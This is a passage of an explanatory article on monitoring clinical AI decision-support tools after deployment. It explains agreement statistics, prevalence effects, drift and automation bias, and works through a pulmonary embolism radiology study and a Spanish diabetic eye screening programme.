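# Monitoring clinical AI decision support after deployment: how agreement with clinicians and performance change over time

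## What agreement between clinicians and AI measures, and why it moves

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, risk score or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Many of these tools now use artificial intelligence (AI). One program may mark suspected bleeding on a head CT scan, while another uses the medical record to estimate a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Radiology has more of these tools than any other specialty. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI-enabled devices by December 2024, of which 777 were for radiology.

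After a hospital deploys a tool, it needs to know whether the tool still performs as it did in testing. The quickest check is how often clinicians agree with it. That rate can rise or fall over months or years even if the software gets no better or worse, because it also depends on which patients the hospital treats and how clinicians use the tool.

A 2016 US statute excludes certain decision-support functions from the category of medical devices, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition for this exclusion is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on the software (quoted in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Every case therefore yields two conclusions, the software's and the clinician's, either of which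 may be wrong.

### What a hospital can record, and when

A hospital can store an AI tool's input, its output and what the clinician did next within minutes of a run. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that logs all of this for every run, along with the time and the model version. Without the version, reviewers could not later distinguish a change in the software from a change in the patients.

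The clinician's response is the least reliable of these records. Some systems put an agree/disagree button on the screen, but one of the 16 radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed objected that "some will click, some won't click", and that people click on the errors more than on the normal cases. The more common method in those interviews was to compare the AI's output on past cases with the radiologist's written report, though ten of the 16 had no routine monitoring yet because their projects were still at an early stage. Reading reports by hand is slow. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) instead used a group of language models to read the reports and check a commercial detector of brain bleeds.

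The best available evidence of a patient's true condition, which statisticians call the reference standard, usually arrives later. It may be a biopsy, an expert panel's verdict or the results of follow-up. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that this evidence is often delayed, costly or unavailable once a tool is in use. If the AI and the radiologist both call a scan clear and the patient never comes back, the hospital may never learn whether they were right.

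Many hospitals fill the gap by treating the radiologist's report as the truth. The resulting figure may be called "accuracy", but it measures agreement. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) addresses this substitution. The agency wrote it for makers of diagnostic tests, long before most current AI tools existed, but the same arithmetic applies. The guidance also advises against judging a test by a procedure that uses the test's own result, since that tends to overstate agreement. A report that a radiologist wrote while viewing the AI's output has much the same problem.

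### The measures

For a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, each case falls into one of four cells.

| | Clinician: positive | Clinician: negative |
|---|---|---|
| AI: positive | a | b |
| AI: negative | c | d |

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the clinician's and the AI's conclusions match, (a + d) / (a + b + c + d). Flag acceptance is the share of the AI's positive outputs that the clinician accepts, a / (a + b). Cells b and c hold the overrides, which are decisions that go against the AI. In b the clinician dismisses a flag, and in c the clinician finds something the AI did not flag.

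Two tests can have the same overall agreement rate and still behave very differently. In an FDA example, two tests each match a comparison method in 96.5% of 572 patients, but one is positive in 97.6% of the patients who test positive by the comparison method and the other in only 67.8%. The agency therefore discourages reporting overall agreement alone and recommends reporting agreement separately for the comparison method's positives and negatives. When the clinician is the comparison, agreement on positives is a / (a + c). This is easy to confuse with flag acceptance, which has the same numerator but is divided by the AI's positives rather than the clinician's.

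Calculating three further quantities requires knowing which patients actually have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom a reader or tool calls positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader or tool calls negative. Prevalence is the share of patients in a given period who have the condition.

When a condition is rare, two readers can agree a great deal without seeing the same things. A teaching example in *Reliability and measurement error*, a chapter from a University of California course, has two radiologists who each call five of 200 films abnormal and never pick the same film. They still agree on 190 films, or 95%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), tries to correct for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

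κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two parties' shares of positive calls plus the product of their shares of negative calls. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two radiologists above have a kappa slightly below zero.

### What can change between two periods

Any of these measures can move for reasons unrelated to how good the AI is. Researchers call it drift when a tool's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and the correct answers change over time. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three forms. In covariate shift, the patient population changes, for instance from old to young, but the same findings still indicate the same disease. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it.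 In concept shift, the same findings come to indicate something else, as when a new guideline changes the criteria for a diagnosis. A hospital looking for an explanation will find it more practical to ask where the change came from. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, collected examples from across medicine, including most of those below.

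A change in the patients is the first possible cause to check when agreement changes. Influenza is seasonal, and a city hospital that takes over rural practices gains a different population. The case mix, meaning the make-up of the patients by age, illness, severity and route of arrival, can change substantially in a short time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of 117,065 scans for blood clots in the lungs, the emergency department's share of scans rose from 56.1% before the AI was introduced to 74.5% afterwards. Radiologists called about 10% of scans positive in both periods, so the case mix can change a lot without much change in the rate of positive findings.

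Equipment and data feeds change too. One hip fracture model turned out to depend on which scanner had taken the image. A more sensitive blood test for heart damage changes what a detectable result means, and a routine update to the records system can redefine a variable that a model uses without anyone noticing.

Agreement may change because the tool itself has changed. A vendor may release a new version, or someone may change the threshold, the score above which the tool raises a flag. Chow and colleagues point out that US vendors can now make some changes after deployment without a new FDA submission, if the agency has approved a plan for them in advance. A user who misses the release note will see the change in agreement but won't know its cause.

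Clinicians' habits also change as new staff arrive, a department adopts a new standard set of orders, or people get used to a tool and stop questioning it. Finlayson and colleagues cite a mammography system that radiologists relied on so heavily that their own sensitivity fell. This is called automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better.

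A tool's measured performance also depends on how diagnoses are defined and recorded. Payment rules that favoured a diagnosis of sepsis led to a measurable rise in documented sepsis, and professional bodies occasionally redefine disorders. Either can make a tool look better or worse even when patients and their care have not changed.

Several of these changes can occur in the same month, and a simple before-and-after comparison will not separate their effects. Small numbers of cases also add noise, so some hospitals use control charts, which are plots with limits that show when variation is greater than expected by chance.

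### Fewer sick patients, same skill

Of these causes, a change in prevalence has the effect that is easiest to calculate exactly. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a clinician has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. Suppose also that their errors are independent given whether the patient has the disease. Among patients with the disease, the clinician is then equally likely to miss a case whether or not the AI misses it, and the same holds for false alarms among patients without the disease.

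Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, gives the equations. Each party's share of positive calls is

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

and the share of cases that both call positive is

prevalence × (AI sensitivity × clinician sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (AI false-alarm rate × clinician false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The other cells follow by subtraction. The table applies this to 10,000 patients in each of two periods, with prevalence at 20% in the first and 5% in the second.

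| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 500 |
| Both positive | 1,718 | 437 |
| AI positive, clinician negative | 482 | 488 |
| AI negative, clinician positive | 342 | 228 |
| Both negative | 7,458 | 8,847 |
| Agreement rate | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Chance agreement | 66.5% | 85.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Flag acceptance | 78% | 47% |

One measure has gone up and two have gone down, although neither the clinician nor the AI has become better or worse. The agreement rate rises because the two agree on 93.2% of healthy patients but only 86% of sick ones, and the second period has more healthy patients. Flag acceptance falls from 78% to 47% because correct flags drop from 1,800 to 450, while false ones rise from 400 to 475. The clinician dismisses almost the same number of flags in both periods, 482 and then 488. Clinicians are treating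 each kind of patient exactly as before, but a manager who saw only the drop in acceptance could mistake it for a loss of trust in the tool.

Kappa falls because chance agreement has risen. When nearly everyone is healthy, two readers who mostly answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever their skill, and kappa discounts most of that agreement. In Gwet's example, two raters each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They agree on 82% of subjects at every prevalence, but kappa is 0.64 at 50% prevalence, 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%.

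Statisticians have known for decades that kappa depends on prevalence, and they still disagree about what to do. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, described a "strong dependence of kappa on true prevalence" and recommended studying reliability in a population that resembles the one where the measurement will be used. Gwet accepts that an agreement measure varies with prevalence but considers the way kappa varies perverse, and proposes AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the example above, AC1 rises from 0.88 to 0.92 while kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.51. Two respectable corrections for chance therefore move in opposite directions on the same cases, which seems a good reason to keep the four counts and not base a verdict on either statistic.

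A hypothetical FDA example also shows that agreement between two tests can change when only prevalence does. Prevalence falls from 23.2% to 7%, while both tests perform as before in sick patients and in healthy ones. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, but agreement among patients who test positive by the comparison method falls from 90.9% to 76.8%.

Real hospitals will not match the worked example exactly. Sensitivity may change with prevalence, because cases may also be milder and harder to detect when disease is less common. The AI and the clinician also probably do not err independently, a concern Thompson and Walter raised about paired measurements in general. Faint abnormalities are hard for both, and a clinician who has seen the AI's answer is no longer an independent reader. If the AI's and the clinician's errors overlapped as much as their error rates allow, agreement at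 20% prevalence would be 96.6% instead of 91.8%, with every sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

A change in the software could also lower flag acceptance. If prevalence stays at 20% but someone lowers the AI's threshold, its sensitivity might rise to 95% and its specificity fall to 90%. Flag acceptance would then drop from 78% to 67%. On a dashboard, this would look like a smaller version of the drop produced by a healthier group of patients.

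### When clinicians accept every output

Now suppose the same clinician comes to accept everything the same AI puts out. The agreement rate and flag acceptance rise to 100% and kappa rises to 1, their highest possible values, but the clinician's conclusions now have the AI's error rates. Missed disease doubles from 5% to 10% of patients who have it, and false alarms rise from 2% to 5% of patients who do not. Among 10,000 patients at 20% prevalence, missed cases rise from 100 to 200 and false alarms from 160 to 400.

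If a clinician agrees with this AI more often than the AI is right, some of that agreement must be on shared mistakes. At 20% prevalence the AI is right in 94% of cases, so a clinician who was always right would agree with it 94% of the time. If the agreement rate is 97%, both must be wrong in at least 3% of cases. But full acceptance is not always harmful. A clinician who missed 20% of disease when working alone would miss only 10% by always deferring to this AI, and the agreement rate would be 100%.

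Disagreements are also hard to interpret on their own. In a mammography study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed in some respect from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations, and a specialist who reviewed those cases sided with the original report in all but two. The tasks were different, and the lung study counted a mismatch in the size or position of a nodule as a discrepancy, but the results still suggest that a hospital can't assume the same party is usually wrong in every setting.

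Reviewing the disagreements, as the lung study did, is often useful but misses cases where both parties made the same mistake. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, the two methods agree on 211 and are both wrong about seven of those. Six of the seven are among the 51 patients who have the disease, and a review of the nine disagreements would find none of them. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from disagreements alone, and recommends checking at least some of the agreed cases against a reference standard as well. Without that check, a change in agreement needs an explanation and cannot be treated as a measure of accuracy.

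## Pulmonary embolism scans: radiologists rejected fewer AI flags after the first year

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. When doctors suspect one, they order a CT scan with contrast dye, and a radiologist looks through hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps in the bright vessels. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis, examines what happened after a large academic health system gave its radiologists an AI tool for this task. It covers 117,063 scans of 84,640 patients between May 2012 and August 2024. The 389 radiologists who signed the reports worked at eight sites, which began using the tool on different dates between August 2019 and July 2022.

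### The tool and the agreement rates

The AI classifies each scan as positive or negative for pulmonary embolism as it arrives. If a scan is positive, the software moves it to the top of the reading queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Negative scans keep their place in the queue and get a grey marker.

For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so reordering the scans could rarely make a difference, and the alert worked mainly as a second opinion during the reading. Reordering can save time where scans have to wait. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar tool at one academic centre cut report turnaround time for positive scans by 22 minutes in working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays, when scans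 arrived more slowly, it saved about 3 minutes, which could have been due to chance.

Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of cases when it flagged a clot and in 97% when it did not. Most of this gap follows from clots being rare, although the authors conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. Among the 53,880 scans with both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis, the AI alone found a clot in 1.7% (roughly 940 scans) and the radiologist alone in 1.6% (roughly 850). Radiologists therefore overrode positive and negative results about equally often. The disagreement rate is higher for positive results because the AI flagged only about one scan in ten.

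Overall agreement was 96.7% (a kappa of about 0.8). Two human readers may not agree much more often. In *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations*, residents and staff radiologists agreed on 96.5% of scans for clots, excluding those that either reader called indeterminate.

### The fall in rejected flags, and the spread between radiologists

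In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's flags. By year two they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3% of the scans where the AI found none.

Rejection rates varied widely among individual radiologists. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags to rejecting none. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later become more independent. But small numbers could also produce much of this pattern. The less busy half of the radiologists signed only about 23 of these scans each, or two or three flags per person over the whole period. For a radiologist with two flags, a single rejection raises the rate from zero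 to 50%.

Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, while years of experience made no clear difference. The researchers also measured engagement by how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over an alert before signing. Those who hovered over about 26% of alerts accepted the most flags, 91%, while those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both accepted 81%. The researchers suggest that radiologists who hovered least ignore the alerts, while those who hovered most examine them and find reasons to disagree. That is plausible, but the logs list every hover as exactly one minute long, so a glance can't be distinguished from a careful look. The logs also don't record whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

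### Workload and deaths

The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the AI was introduced and 10.4 afterwards. The average time from order to diagnosis hardly changed, going from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. The authors suggest a possible productivity gain but acknowledge that staffing and long-run growth could also explain the figures. Growth is a serious alternative explanation because monthly volume had already tripled from 300 to 900 scans between 2013 and 2020. The time from order to diagnosis also includes the wait for the scan itself, so it is an imprecise measure of reading speed.

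The paper's abstract reports no change in mortality, but its table shows deaths within 30 days rising from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference of 0.79 percentage points, which has a standard error of 0.15. One-year mortality was nearly the same in both periods, at 11.7% and 11.8%. These rates are unadjusted, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic and more emergency patients, so the rise is not evidence that the AI did harm. Still, the study can't be cited as showing that outcomes held steady. Faster reports may do little for survival anyway. AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a news report on another study of AI in embolism care, quotes a researcher who doubted that report speed was limiting patients' outcomes.

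### Calendar time and time since deployment

The graph behind the 30% and 12% figures counts years from the first site's launch in August 2019, even for scans from sites that launched later. Only three sites had two years' experience by "year two."

| Site | AI went live | Scans, 2012–2024 | Time in use by the end of August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2019 | 47,175 | 24 months |
| 3 | August 2019 | 19,849 | 24 months |
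| 2 | September 2019 | 20,556 | almost 24 months |
| 7 | July 2020 | 2,625 | 13 months |
| 4 | November 2020 | 11,725 | 9 months |
| 6 | November 2020 | 4,628 | 9 months |
| 8 | July 2021 | 200 | 1 month |
| 5 | July 2022 | 10,305 | not yet live |

If the later sites rejected few flags from the start, their arrival would have lowered the average even if nobody had changed their behaviour. That can't explain the whole drop, so something must have changed at the original sites too. The graph leaves out site 8 because of its size. If the average gives each of the other seven sites equal weight, and the three original sites had kept rejecting 30% of flags, the four newcomers would have had to reject practically none to bring the average down to 12%.

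The staggered start dates could help explain the decline. If rejection rates at sites 4 and 6 began near 30% in November 2020 and then fell, experience with the tool would be the likely cause. If they began near 12%, the cause would more likely be something that affected every site at once, such as a software update. The graph has a line for each site, but the paper doesn't report starting rates for the later ones. Those rates would also be hard to interpret, because many radiologists worked at several sites and some may have already used the tool elsewhere. It would be better to measure time from each radiologist's first flag. The paper describes a plan to use the staggered rollout to estimate the AI's causal effects.

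Staff turnover also makes the trend harder to interpret. In the AI period, the average radiologist read these scans in only about 20 different months, so the yearly percentiles compare partly different groups of people. Rejections could have fallen simply because sceptics left and newcomers were more willing to accept flags.

### Patients and software

The growing share of emergency patients doesn't explain the fall, because rejections followed the same course among emergency scans alone. Over the whole AI period, radiologists rejected 15.9% of flags on emergency scans and 17.2% on others, a difference that could be due to chance.

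A higher share of patients with clots would raise flag acceptance, but only a very large change could explain the whole increase from 70% to 88%. The odds that a patient has a clot would have to triple, for example from a prevalence of 7% to 19%. The monthly share of positive diagnoses stayed between 7% and 14% and showed no visible trend. Thompson and colleagues saw the share rise at their hospital from 13.3% before the AI to 16.2% afterwards, but a shift of that size would lift acceptance only from 70% to about 75%. The patients may still have changed in subtler ways. The first year included the start of the pandemic, when scan numbers dipped, and clots may have been larger or easier to see in some periods than in others.

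Changes to the software are harder to rule out as a reason for the drop in rejections. During the study, the vendor improved the interface and tied it more closely to the queue and the image viewer, but the paper doesn't say when. It describes the core functionality as consistent but doesn't list the versions of the algorithm. An update that produced fewer false flags would lower rejections even if the radiologists didn't change how they judged them.

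If radiologists had simply started accepting more of the same flags, rightly or wrongly, they would have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans, a rise of around a fifth. A better algorithm would have left the number of diagnosed clots about the same and cut the share of scans flagged, from perhaps 12.7% to 10.1%. The rate of positive diagnoses stayed steady, which slightly favours the idea that the algorithm improved. This is weak evidence because the monthly rate swings widely and other changes could have cancelled out a rise. The AI's flag rate for each year would be more informative, and any hospital with such a tool can look it up.

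### Learning or automation bias

If at least part of the fall in rejections did come from the radiologists, they may have learned from how flagged cases turned out that the AI was right more often than they had assumed, or they may have stopped checking the flags. The authors suggest both explanations, along with institutional pressure to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits, but don't choose among them.

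Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned from experience, in which case many of the flags they rejected in the first year were real clots, or because of automation bias, in which case many of the flags they accepted later were false. An expert panel could tell which explanation is right by re-reading a sample of flagged scans from both years without knowing the date, the AI's answer or the original report. This study had no such panel, and panels at other hospitals have reached nearly opposite results.

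The trade outlet DOTmed reports a study in which adjudicators sided with the radiologist on 85.6% of rejected clot flags. If the same had been true here in the first year, about 26 of every 100 flags would have been false. Unless the software had improved, radiologists who later rejected only 12 in 100 would then have been accepting at least 14 false ones in every 100. That would be serious automation bias, with patients taking blood thinners for clots they didn't have.

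In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, by contrast, expert re-reading showed that radiologists' reports had missed 60 of 717 clots, mostly in the smallest branches of the pulmonary arteries. The AI had raised only two false alarms, and when it alone found a clot, it was nearly always right. At a hospital like that, a fall in rejections would mostly mean fewer missed clots. The published figures don't show which of the two this health system resembles more.

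### Why the follow-up scans don't settle it

Repeat scans are the study's only follow-up evidence on individual patients. Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with the AI, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and AI agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 54% of cases. When the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, the two agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. Radiologists did not reject a flag again in any of these cases.

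These percentages are based on very few patients. They are consistent with about 48 patients in the first group and 26 in the second. Zero out of 26 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

The patients who came back were also unrepresentative. About 9% returned when only the radiologist had found a clot, compared with 3.5% when both the radiologist and the AI had called the scan clear. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as the selective labels problem: whether a patient gets further tests depends on the diagnosis those tests are meant to check.

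Treatment also makes the second scan hard to interpret. A patient diagnosed with a clot normally gets blood thinners, and the clot may be gone by the second scan, so a clear result is what one would expect if the radiologist was right. In the paper, even when the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. The second scan can also mislead when the radiologist dismissed the AI's flag. If the dismissal was wrong, the clot might still clear naturally, and if the flag was false, the patient might develop a real clot two weeks later.

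### What experiments show about over-reliance and under-reliance

In an experiment, researchers can know the right answer in advance and show the same readers wrong advice. The largest effects come from experiments that often show wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

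*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 63% of cases unremarkable without false AI marks on the images, but only 23% with them. The rate for very experienced readers didn't change. The clot study found no such pattern by experience, but it could count only rejected flags, not wrongly accepted ones.

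Testing readers with a tool that is wrong 30% of the time shows how well they resist bad advice, but gives little indication of how many patients a more accurate tool would harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). The pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of those, but in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. Counting all 93 as automation bias would have overstated it almost eightfold.

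Workload could matter as well, since each radiologist was reading many more scans. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Comparing AI outputs with reports would also miss some over-reliance. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the breast imaging cases they classified correctly.

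Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite bias. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions, and compared their estimates with the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved closer to the AI's but didn't become more accurate on average.

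To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds of disease after seeing the AI = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A reader who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, so the reader gives the AI too much weight relative to their own judgement. Automation neglect, which the radiologists showed, means that b is smaller than d. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray as their own reading, so they partly counted the same information twice. This double counting explains how an AI can mislead people even when they underweight it. Confident predictions that disease was absent helped the radiologists, while uncertain predictions did harm. The clot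 tool gives only a yes or a no, so its users can't see which flags are uncertain.

This is hard to apply directly to the clot scans, where the task was different and the radiologists had years to get used to the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. But if radiologists at these hospitals also began by giving the AI too little weight, the 30% of flags they rejected in the first year would have included many good ones, and some of the later fall in rejections would have come from correcting that mistake. They could then have come to trust the AI too much and accepted flags they should have questioned. Learning and automation bias could each explain part of the fall.

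## Diabetic eye screening in Spain: agreement before and after the AI arrived

Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors in a Spanish eye screening programme agreed with an AI tool before they could see its answers. The embolism study couldn't measure this for radiologists because it has no AI results from before the tool went live. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, Pinto and colleagues ran the tool on five years of stored photographs and compared its answers with what the doctors had decided at the time. They then followed the same doctors for three and a half years after the tool went live. The comparison covers 19,828 screenings before and 22,962 after.

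### The pathway and the tool

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, is the leading cause of vision loss among working-age adults in developed countries. Early treatment can prevent the worst of it. Since 2015 the University Hospital of Navarre has invited its patients with type 2 diabetes to have their retinas photographed every year. A nurse takes the pictures, usually two of each eye, without drops to widen the pupil. One of four specially trained general practitioners (GPs) then reviews them remotely. The GP should refer the patient to an ophthalmologist if the photographs show more than mild disease (anything beyond tiny bulges in the vessel walls) or are too poor to judge. The ophthalmologist reviews the photographs, along with the patient's history and blood sugar results, and decides whether the patient needs an eye examination in person. Patients who need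 one leave the screening programme until an ophthalmologist sends them back.

The tool, NaIA-RD, was developed locally because none of the six commercial products the hospital considered fitted its cameras, patients and software well enough. Since 1 July 2020, GPs have seen the tool's proposal before they assess the photographs. It proposes a referral for retinopathy, a referral because the image is ungradable, or no referral. It circles suspicious spots when it suspects retinopathy, and it supplies a higher-contrast copy of each photograph. If the GP accepts the proposal, the system writes the clinical report, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. This could raise agreement whether or not the AI is right.

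### A baseline from old photographs

Between 2015 and mid-2020, the GPs made their decisions without seeing any AI output. Pinto and colleagues later ran the tool on the same photographs to measure how well its results agreed with the GPs' independent decisions. Agreement was low in 2019, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20. In 2023, when the GPs could see the tool's proposals on the screen, kappa was 0.48.

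The overlap between the two sets of referrals changed most. Suppose the AI would have flagged 25% of patients in 2019 and the GPs referred 15%. A kappa of 0.20 would then mean the AI would have flagged only about half of the patients the GPs referred. After deployment, the AI had flagged about 91% of the patients the GPs referred. The GPs still rejected half of the AI's flags, but they had almost stopped referring patients the AI had not flagged.

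José Andonegui, the hospital's ophthalmologist and a co-author of the paper, gives the full counts for about the first 19 months in his slides, *Evolución del circuito de cribado de retinopatía diabética. Un trabajo en común*. The table comes from these slides.

| | GP: refer | GP: do not refer |
|---|---|---|
| AI: refer | 1,541 | 1,718 |
| AI: do not refer | 127 | 5,704 |

The GPs and the AI agreed on 79.7% of these 9,090 screenings. Chance alone would have produced 59.0% agreement, so kappa is 0.51. For the whole period from July 2020 to December 2023, kappa was 0.55. Agreement must therefore have been higher in 2022 than in 2023, and the rise from 0.20 to 0.48 was not steady.

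This baseline has weaknesses. The tool could grade only 81% of the earlier screenings, compared with more than 99% of the later ones, because some stored images could not be retrieved. If the missing images came mostly from particular years or cameras, the early figures could be off. The developers had also trained and tuned the software on about 26,000 photographs from the hospital, and they describe excluding only the patients in a separate test set. The software had therefore probably been trained on some of the baseline photographs, and it may grade those better than new ones. The comparison also assumes that the same version of the software graded both periods.

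### Four doctors with different criteria

The GPs screened random patients from the same population, so each GP should have received a similar mix. If one GP refers 6% of patients and another refers 29% over the same period, differences between their patients are unlikely to be the reason. The table shows the period after deployment. The AI's flag rates can be calculated from the published agreement and referral rates.

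| | GP 1 | GP 2 | GP 3 | GP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenings | 10,543 | 6,902 | 5,089 | 428 |
| Flagged by the AI | 27% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Referred by the GP | 6.3% | 16.7% | 29.2% | 11.7% |
| Flag acceptance | 23% | 61% | 87% | 29% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Examined in person | 3.8% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 6.1% |

The AI flagged similar shares of the first three GPs' patients, which suggests that these GPs saw similar people. GP 4's share was higher, probably because GP 4 left in 2021 and used the tool only while many photographs were poor. Random assignment makes doctors comparable only when they work during the same period.

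GP 1's agreement with the AI had been falling before deployment, reaching a kappa of 0.05 in 2019, barely above chance. Afterwards it stayed between 0.20 and 0.32, which is low but close to the highest value GP 1 could have reached without referring more people. When a GP refers 6.3% of patients and the AI flags 27%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.31, even if the AI flags every patient the GP refers. The AI did flag nearly all the patients GP 1 referred. GP 1 seems to have followed the AI on which patients to refer, but referred far fewer than it flagged.

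Pinto and colleagues attribute the differences between GPs to their screening criteria and suggest that trust in AI may also vary. GPs may also differ in skill. Economists have made a similar comparison between radiologists in US emergency departments, where hospitals assign chest X-rays almost at random, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*. The Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that differences in diagnostic accuracy explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed pneumonia in that work. A GP who refers few patients may have a high bar for referral or may be missing small haemorrhages. A hospital would set clearer criteria in the first case and provide training in the second.

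The pooled figure depends heavily on how the screenings are divided among the GPs. GP 1 handled 46% of the screenings after deployment and accounted for more than two-thirds of all rejected flags. If GP 1 had left and GPs 2 and 3 had shared the work in their existing proportions, pooled kappa would have been 0.74 instead of 0.55, and flag acceptance would have been 73% instead of 49%, without any doctor changing a decision. If GP 1 had instead done three-quarters of the screenings, kappa would have been about 0.43. A change in how the work was divided could explain the fall between 2022 and 2023, but the published caseloads aren't broken down by year, so this can't be checked.

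Staff turnover can't explain the overall rise since 2019, though. All three GPs who stayed agreed with the AI more after deployment than before, and GP 4 handled too few patients to change the overall agreement much.

The choice of GP also changes how good the AI appears to be. In Andonegui's slides, the same software has a specificity of 69%, 87% or 92%, depending on which of three GPs' decisions are treated as correct. If a hospital checked the AI against its own doctors' decisions, the measured specificity could jump when a doctor retired.

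### Poor photographs in 2020 and 2021

The AI proposed referral for 34% of screenings in 2020 and 35% in 2021, then 24.6% in 2022 and 18% in 2023. The drop after 2021 was mainly because the AI called fewer screenings ungradable. That share rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. The share it flagged for retinopathy stayed between 11.6% and 17.2% throughout.

When the photographs got worse, the GPs looked for signs of disease in images they would previously have called ungradable, rather than referring more people. Pinto and colleagues regard this as a sensible adaptation, possibly to the pandemic, that spared the ophthalmologists extra work. As a result, the GPs also rejected many flags that the tool had raised for image quality alone.

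The software's image-quality check was also its least tested part. The hospital's own test set contained only 15 ungradable eyes, and the tool caught about half of them. On one outside collection of photographs, it called 38% of the usable images ungradable. Some of the image-quality flags that GPs rejected may therefore have been false. The tool records the reason for each flag, so a hospital can at least calculate acceptance separately for disease flags and image-quality flags.

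### Whether the screening got better

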